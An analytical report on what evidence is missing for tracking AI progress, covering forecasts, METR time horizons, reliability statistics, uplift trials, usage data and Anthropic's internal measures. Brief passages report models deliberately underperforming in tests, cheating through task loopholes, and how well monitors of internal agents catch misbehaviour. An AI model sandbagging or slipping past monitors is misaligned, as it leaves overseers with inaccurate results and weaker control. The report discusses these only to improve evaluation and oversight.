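Because the live test items would be secret, outsiders would have to trust the observatory's judgement, and companies would have a strong reason to influence it. Publishing retired items would let others check past work without spoiling current tests. The observatory would still need early access to models, or its warnings would come only after release.

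### Forecasts as an alarm

Forecasts can substitute for a trend when there is no long series of past scores. Evaluators could ask forecasters for a range of likely scores on a new test and investigate if a model scores above it. This works well only if the forecasters are usually about right.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

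An alarm based on such forecasts would have gone off repeatedly. Progress was faster than expected each time, but people would soon have learned to ignore the alarm. Organisers could correct for the bias by shifting later forecasts upwards. However, Todd's record covers only one period of rapid progress, in which many forecasts probably failed for the same reasons, so the correction could be wrong if progress slowed.

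People can also easily overreact to one surprising model. After Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if time horizons began to double every month from an estimated 87 hours, they would pass 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. It called this unlikely and said Mythos Preview's jump was probably an outlier. METR reported 27 hours in November, far below that projection even allowing for its different tasks.

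Forecasts are more useful when people record them before a test, with probabilities, and update them on a fixed schedule. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to a score above 60% has stated what result would be surprising. If several forecasters with different methods all miss in the same direction, evaluators should investigate the model and also revise their estimate of the trend.

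## What test data on model limits are missing

Early-warning methods are mostly designed to detect successes. There is less evidence of what models can't do, because a failed test may be due to a limit of the model or a fault in the testing. The task may be impossible as written, or the model may have reached its computing limit one step from the answer.

### When a failure is evidence of a limit

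A model's failure is good evidence of a limit once evaluators have tried hard to get it to succeed and have checked other explanations. One attempt isn't enough. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect and compared five models on the same tasks. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of GPT-4o fell from about nine minutes to six. The intervals around these estimates are wide, but both models scored significantly higher with the old software in a task-by-task comparison, so some of their failures on Inspect probably came from the setup. The other three models showed no significant difference.

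Evaluators should also test larger budgets. METR checks after its runs whether a model had enough text allowance to finish. A stronger check is to raise the allowance and see whether the model solves more items. Suppose it solves 20% of items at $5 each, 30% at $10 and 38% at $20. Its failures at $5 are then partly due to the budget, and the limit of its ability is still unknown. If the figures were 20%, 21% and 21%, spending more would be unlikely to help.

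Someone also has to read the transcripts of failed attempts, because the fault is often in the task. When METR prepared its January task set, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or loopholes made cheating easy. Transcripts may also show a model doing badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes improved automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance, and warns that capable models may moderate their performance in tests.

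A human baseline shows whether a task is possible. If qualified people complete the task with the same instructions and tools, and the model doesn't, the failure probably reflects a limit of the model. If nobody completes it, the model's failure is weak evidence of a limit. METR's task sets include some tasks that no human tester completed.

A well-supported claim about a limit might read: "In December 2026, model X solved none of 40 tasks that at least two of three engineers had completed. Two teams tried three scaffolds and budgets of up to $200 per task, and reviewers found no faulty tasks and no sign that the model had deliberately underperformed." The date matters because a better scaffold could overturn the claim a month later, even if the model hasn't changed.

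### METR's update of November 2026

The broadest recent evidence on limits comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. It covers work in AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, and tasks that are more open-ended.

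On tasks with checkable answers, METR found few limits. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same work. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

The new doubling time, about 110 days, lies between METR's two January figures, which were 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure by itself is therefore not a sign that progress has sped up.

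The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the growth rate because only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set have reliable human times. Even the incomplete human times for the older sets took several researcher-years to collect.

Results from a small number of long tasks also depend heavily on chance. Suppose a model passes six of 12 tasks that each take a person about 27 hours. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, those 12 results alone would fit a horizon anywhere from about eight to 96 hours. Results from shorter tasks help narrow this range, but only if the curve has the same shape for short and long tasks.

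Errors in the human times add to this. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, allowed for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could become as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

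Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. If four people try a task and only the fastest finishes, the recorded time is too short for a typical professional, so the ability of a model that passes the task is underestimated. METR's own correction for errors in task times lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by more than a third. The two corrections address different errors, and nobody has yet combined them, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

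METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The chart would then understate both the horizons of the best models and the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

The clearest weaknesses appeared on tasks that a computer can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year ago.

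These two results are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's standard without being good enough to use. The individual ratings and the wording of the scale would show whether that is the case. Designing evaluations and grading philosophy are also a narrow sample of work that needs judgement, and METR's staff may have particular tastes in evaluations.

A judgement about one model can rest on even less evidence. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview, and on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It made this claim about the model's limits with access to the model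 and some information from the company, but without the fuller internal evidence it gathered in October.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model can have an ability and still be too unreliable to use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means getting the same result when nothing has changed. Robustness means coping with rephrased instructions, altered data formats and tools that fail. Predictability means that an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures do limited damage.

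The Princeton team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. For τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, the team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. In separate runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

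Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Most still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

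Recent models break fewer rules than earlier models, and their confidence is closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they are no better at identifying which of their own answers are wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check.

The consistency measure scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that passes all five runs scores 1, one that passes four scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04. A model that fails all five also scores 1, because its results never vary. If a new model solves half its attempts at a task that older models always failed, it scores lower on consistency than they did, even though it is more capable at that task. Part of the slow progress may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks at the edge of their ability. Rabanser and colleagues intend the measure to be separate from capability,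 so this isn't an error, but readers who take "consistent" to mean "dependable" will misjudge some models.

Faulty tasks do not seem to explain the inconsistency. Removing the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks raised accuracy and made confidence match results better, because the test no longer marked correct answers as wrong. But removing them did not reliably improve consistency.

The result may not carry over to other work. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at METR's software tasks mostly had the same outcome, which suggests that much of the failure depends on the task rather than luck. GAIA and τ-bench involve web pages and simulated customers, where more can vary between runs. The team also used one scaffold for each benchmark.

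### How many runs it takes to rule out failure

Even a small failure rate makes at least one failure likely over repeated use. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An employer who gives the agent ten invoices a day would see at least one mistake on about two days in three.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more runs than most evaluations include. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. After 300 such runs, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that ran 1,000 times a day would fail about ten times a day. In general, *n* runs without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, at the same confidence level.

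| True success rate per run | Chance of ten successes in a row | Clean runs needed to support that rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 99% | 90% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 2,995 |

Five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, are enough to show that inconsistency is common across many tasks, but too few to show that an agent is dependable on any one of them. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

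These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. If the 300 clean runs were six attempts at each of 50 tasks, and repeated attempts at a task always gave the same result, the evaluator would have only 50 independent results. The agent could then still fail on about 6% of similar tasks. Repeated attempts would be the right test if the agent handled the same ten invoices every day, but if the invoices are new each time, the evaluator needs new tasks.

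### The missing data and the studies that would supply them

**Transcripts of failed runs, labelled by cause.** METR publishes its raw results and analysis code, so outsiders can reanalyse its time horizons, but the raw results show only which tasks a model failed, not why. An evaluator could draw 200 failed runs at random and have two people independently record the cause of each failure, such as a mistake by the model, a faulty task, a broken tool, an exhausted budget or a refusal. With 200 runs, the margin of error for each cause's share would be at most about 7 percentage points. If the tasks have to stay private, the evaluator could publish the causes and item numbers without the text.

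**Human times for tasks of days or weeks.** Having three people attempt each of 20 tasks of about 40 hours would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, or $240,000 at $100 an hour. For tasks that take a month, the cost would be about $1 million. The organisers should assign people to tasks at random, so that the strongest people don't all get the hardest work. They should also keep the records of everyone who gives up, because even without a finishing time, it is useful to know that a person who stopped after 50 hours would have needed longer.

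Randomly assigning people to tasks would answer the question that ErnestScribbler could not. Some people would get tasks they can't do, so the study would pay for many hours of failed attempts. A cheaper design would have several people of differing skill attempt a few of the tasks and use their results to adjust those from the remaining tasks.

Test data are missing for work without quick feedback, such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. A laboratory could collect proposals from models and from its own researchers, remove the names, choose some at random and pursue them for six months. If 30% of the human proposals and 15% of the models' led to a useful result, the study would need about 120 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories could spare the staff. A smaller study could ask experts to rate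 the proposals without pursuing them, but it would measure the experts' preferences rather than the proposals' results.

Human scoring matters even for software. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Its main time-horizon estimates come from automatic scoring, so they don't show how much of the agents' work is ready to use.

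**Reliability over many runs.** A company that wants to hand a routine job to an agent could first test the agent on 300 varied examples, including some with reworded instructions or failing tools. This would cost $3,000 at $10 a run, but $300,000 for week-long tasks at $1,000 a run. For those longer tasks, evaluators would probably have to test each stage separately and accept that they might miss faults that build up over the week.

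**Retests of old failures** are among the missing data, and without them a list of things AI can't do quickly goes out of date. For example, the newest models in the Princeton study came out by mid-2026, before Claude Opus 5.5. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks per model, and METR warns against treating its published results as a complete record. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

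A retest should include the old model as well as the new one. Suppose a model failed 100 items last year. With this year's scaffold, the same model solves 15 of them and its successor solves 60. The new model accounts for 45 of the gains. The other 15 come from better elicitation or from luck, because some of the 100 failures will be on items the old model would usually have passed. Without the old model's second run, all 60 would look like progress between models.

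### Whether weak judgement is a lasting limit

METR's results could mean that models will stay weak at judgement for a long time. Developers have improved coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. The method works best when a computer can check the answer at once. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that way, so on this view progress on judgement will remain slower however good models become at code.

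Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that machine-scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what models can do at work. He derived METR-style horizons from models' scores on a capability index. At an 80% success rate, these were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

The comparison is suggestive, but some of the internal tasks may be impossible, as the commentator himself discusses. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could never complete more than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. Workplace requests rarely come with a human baseline that would reveal such cases. The derived horizons are also estimates, because METR did not test the models on those tasks.

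OpenAI's figures suggest that judgement isn't the only difficulty. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents now complete 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Computers can often test code, so this failure rate would be surprising if agents struggled only with work that requires judgement.

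The other reading is that judgement will improve too, only later. METR's rating of evaluation design rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. Experts have also been wrong about limits recently, most clearly about mathematics that requires novel insight, though that example is weaker evidence than it looks because a computer can check a proof.

The evidence is not enough to choose between the two, although the improvement at evaluation design counts against a fixed limit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks, and said researchers need to do much more work.

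A study to tell these readings apart would keep the same judgement tasks for several years and have people score answers from models and humans without knowing which is which. It should measure how long after reaching a given level of coding models reach the matching level of judgement. Suppose models reach the human level at coding in early 2026 and at evaluation design in early 2027. If they then reach a harder level of coding in late 2026 and the matching level of evaluation design in late 2027, the lag is steady at one year and judgement is following coding. If the second gap is three years, the lag is growing. Judgement scores that stayed flat through several generations of models, despite better elicitation and larger budgets, would be the best evidence for a lasting limit.

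Researchers could also test the proposed cause by training one copy of a model further on checkable tasks only, then comparing its judgement with that of an unchanged copy. If the trained copy did better, skill at checkable work would carry over to judgement, and the shortage of automatic rewards would matter less. If it didn't, developers would need another way to train judgement. Either study would need scorers who agree with each other. If two experts rank the same philosophical arguments quite differently, a model that disagrees with one of them may agree with the other.

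## What data from real use are missing

Even complete test data would not show how much a model helps the people who use it. A model can score well on a test and still have a weak effect at work, because the test may cover only one step of the job. For example, if writing code takes 30% of a programmer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the job takes 73% as long as before, so output rises by only 37%. Users may also fail to get good answers from the model or to recognise bad ones, or they may spend the time they save on checking its work. These problems all contribute to the evaluation gap.

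Different study designs can separate these causes. In a randomised uplift study, researchers randomly assign who may use the model, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from differences between people who choose to use AI and those who don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting scores for people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Suppose novices score 30% alone, the model scores 80% alone, and novices with the model score 40%. The model then has the ability, but the novices are getting little of the benefit.

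Before-and-after records cover people's work in their real jobs for months or years, but those people usually chose when to start using AI. In the field, researchers can count output at successive stages, from first draft to finished product, to see where a gain shrinks.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use the internet only on devices that blocked AI tools. Staff who assessed the samples did not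 know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. With so few finishers, the trial could not have shown much about AI's effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and superforecasters in a companion survey had expected 12% and 27%.

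Partial results favoured AI. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they added the analysis in response to how few people had finished.

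A study done on computers had a very different result from the laboratory study. In it, 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI, according to a comparison of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Both studies used OpenAI's o3 and models from the Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 series, so a weaker generation of models is unlikely to explain the gap. The practical skill needed in the laboratory probably explains part of it. Both groups in the laboratory found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

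The participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

### A company that doubled its merged code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses before-and-after records from a software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged, or accepted, pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

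Because other things changed at the company over those months, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. By this method, AI raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, and some of it may have come from AI too, for example from automated review. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

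The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the extra code put pressure on reviewers, because total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the company relied more on automated review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This suggests there was no sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

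The records are less useful for judging new models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out during the study, and developers who used AI did not gain significantly more than those who did not after any of these releases. This is weak evidence that the models were no better, because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release and the company did not record who used which model.

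### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

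| Stage | Output with AI, relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, which the researchers attribute to weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and people don't review or release software much faster than before. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, output is:

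Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code and H is human effort. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). If H stays at 1, doubling X from 1 to 2 raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A better coding model would then have almost no effect on releases until the human stages also became faster.

The company that He and colleagues studied automated review, which sped up one human stage. But merged pull requests come before releases, so its output of finished products may have grown by much less than 2.09 times. Similarly, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research.

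Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could differ.

### The work developers would not do without AI

Randomised trials avoid the problem of people choosing when to use AI, but only if participants are willing to work without it. METR's study of early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers by 19%. Developers proposed their own tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers from the first study (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase)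 and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

METR now calls this method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

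Holding back tasks can hide most of a gain. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on eight of ten tasks and 80% on the other two. If the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 20%. If a developer holds back the last two, the submitted tasks show a saving of only 5%.

METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Time also became harder to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

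METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its figures, but nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, used assumptions that favour high speed-ups and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. That estimate depends on guesses about tasks that nobody submitted, so it only illustrates how large the bias could be.

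METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but those tasks might not resemble their own work. Having each developer work entirely with or without AI would also reduce that problem, but even fewer people might agree to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay seem the most practical, since people are more likely to give up AI for a week than for several months.

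### Keeping trials up to date

The models in a trial are usually out of date by the time researchers publish it. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Time horizons on METR's software tasks currently double every 3.6 months, a rate at which they would roughly triple in six months. Models may improve at a different rate in laboratory work, but the trial is a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

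Models can also change during a trial. Participants in the biology study gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. One had noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update. Another pointed out that rerunning a trial on a new model, unlike rerunning a benchmark, requires recruiting new participants.

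A standing panel would remove much of that delay. An evaluator could test the skills of 900 people and keep them on call. For each new model, the evaluator would randomly assign 100 people to the new model, 100 to the previous one and 100 to no AI. The group with the previous model is needed because people are also getting better at using AI. Suppose people using that model scored 30% a year ago and score 40% now on equivalent tasks, while the group with the new model scores 55%. The new model then accounts for 15 points of the rise and people's growing skill for 10. Each person should take part only once, so that practice doesn't raise the scores. The developer would also have to keep the old model available and unchanged.

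The evaluator could preregister one protocol, specifying the tasks, main outcome and analysis, and rerun it for every model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version and treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. It also sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but a study would need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect. For an early warning, the usual threshold followed by a repeat trial may be better.

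Measuring partial outcomes would also help, because trials can get those results sooner and with fewer people. A trial needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10%. If 30% of people reach an earlier step without AI and 60% reach it with AI, about 42 in each group are enough. But an early lead may not last. In the biology trial, the group with AI was ahead at nearly every step but no more likely to finish. Evaluators should therefore publish partial results as provisional and keep the trial running.

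Companies that introduce a new model in phases could also run trials cheaply by choosing the first users at random and comparing them with those still waiting.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes how a trial protocol was developed, argues for detailed description over statistical power because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description can show how and why people get stuck. But developers already use uplift results to choose safeguards, which also requires knowing how large the effect is.

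### FRAME and the limits of field evidence

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose a permanent system for studying AI in use. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people work remotely through realistic scenarios with commercial AI systems. The software would log whether participants used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what they did. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same scenarios, so evaluators could compare a system's performance under controlled conditions with its performance when people use it.

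A "metrics hub" would turn these records into regular indicators for organisations that use AI. The indicators would cover how much people use a system, how it fits into their work, differences between groups, signs of harm, value to organisations and longer-term effects on society. One indicator could be how often people have to redo the AI's work.

Schwartz and Waters compare benchmarks to clinical trials and FRAME's evidence to epidemiology, which tracks health in whole populations. The comparison to epidemiology goes too far, because FRAME's measurements would come from its own scenarios rather than live workplaces. They could show that people spend a long time correcting an AI system, but not that a company's reviewers are falling behind its programmers.

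Evidence from live workplaces is weak in a different way, because it may describe an organisation more than a model. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The company paid for unlimited AI use, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. Another company might have a better model but gain less because its review process is slower.

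This objection is convincing for a single company but weaker for a study of many. Suppose 20 organisations each randomly assigned every staff member one of two models. Both groups within an organisation would have the same budget and review rules, so if one model did better in 18 of the 20, it would almost certainly be the better model for that kind of work. An employer deciding whether to buy AI has less need to separate the model's effect from that of its own budget and review process, because both will affect its results.

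### The minimum usage data a developer could release

Developers already hold far more data on real use than a panel could collect, but they publish little of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, and how people use models after release was among the topics companies were least open about. The indicators on use cover the amount of use, types of request, geography, the split between consumers and businesses, and the number of active users.

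Researchers can publish such figures without exposing the underlying records. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) analyses real customer traffic but reports only aggregate figures and task categories. It leaves out prompts, answers, account details and individual customer histories. It also rescales or omits absolute counts to protect commercial information.

A developer could follow the same approach and publish these data every three months for each model version:

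| Data | Form of release | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Index, with the first quarter set at 100 | Whether use is growing or falling |
| Kinds of task | Shares of a random sample of sessions in about 25 fixed categories | Which abilities people rely on, and which still lack good tests |
| Users | Consumer and business shares; broad regions | Whom the figures describe |
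| Outcomes | Shares of sessions that users abandoned, repeated or corrected, by kind of task | Where the model may be failing in ordinary use |
| Agents | Share of tasks finished without human help, by length of task | Whether success on long test tasks carries over to work |
| Changes | Dates of changes to safeguards and default settings | Whether something other than the model could explain a shift |

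With a sample of 10,000 sessions, the margin of error for each category's share of use would be at most about 1 percentage point. For outcomes within a category of 400 sessions, it would be up to 5 points. The developer should merge a category with another if fewer than 1,000 accounts used it or if one customer accounted for more than a tenth of its sessions. Otherwise a competitor might work out what that customer was doing.

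Outcome data would be the most useful and the hardest to interpret. A person may abandon a session because the model failed or because the first answer was enough. The developer could ask a small random sample of users whether they got what they needed, then publish how often their answers matched automatic signals such as abandoned sessions. Usage data don't show what people would have achieved without the new model. The developer could show this by giving the model to randomly chosen users first and publishing how their outcomes differed from those of users still on the old version.

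## Getting at the evidence inside AI companies

Usage figures would cover only the models that customers already have. A developer also holds test results for unreleased models, logs of how its staff use AI, and records of its training runs and how it uses its computing power, or compute. Outsiders need this evidence to learn how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its public ones and whether AI is speeding up work on the next model.

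Data from unreleased models can overturn a conclusion drawn from public ones. For example, the scores of Anthropic's public models suggested a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls that a valid reading of the public data but says it fails once internal models are included. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated growth rate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

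### Three measures of how a company builds AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave three sets of figures on how the company makes its models, rather than on the finished models that benchmarks describe. Park's (2026) summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, lists what outsiders would need in order to verify each measure.

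| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Needed for outside verification |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | A shared method; a check of the AI judge by a third party or another company's model |
| Oversight of AI agents | Monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% in August 2026 | The detection rate for known misbehaviour; independent attempts to defeat the monitors |
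| Compute used for safety research | 6% of research compute, 13–20 July 2026 | Published definitions of the categories; a rerun of the classifier on a random sample |

For the research measure, an AI judge sorts work into levels of automation. Claude led 26% of the work, was at least an equal partner in more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. The 26% figure is useful for tracking one company over time if the judge and the levels stay the same, but small errors by the judge could distort it. If Claude actually led 20% of the work and the judge wrongly counted 7.5% of the rest as led by Claude, the index would show 26%.

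The index also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the work Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. A monitor with full coverage sees every action, but it may not recognise a harmful one. It would block 0.002% of actions if one in 50,000 were harmful and it caught them all, or if one in 10,000 were harmful and it caught only a fifth. To tell these cases apart, testers would have to plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitor stops.

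For the compute measure, a classifier sorts the company's computing work into categories. Safety research got 6% of all research compute and 12% of the compute for AI-led research. A single week is a small sample. If safety research used a constant 6 units a week and other research rose from 94 units to 194 during a large training run, the safety share would fall from 6% to 3% with no change in safety work. The share also depends on what counts as safety research, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

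### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the question the automation index leaves open. AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI systems speed up AI development.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees, saw forecasts for a future model, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. But as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

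The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

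METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, which is broader than what METR measured.

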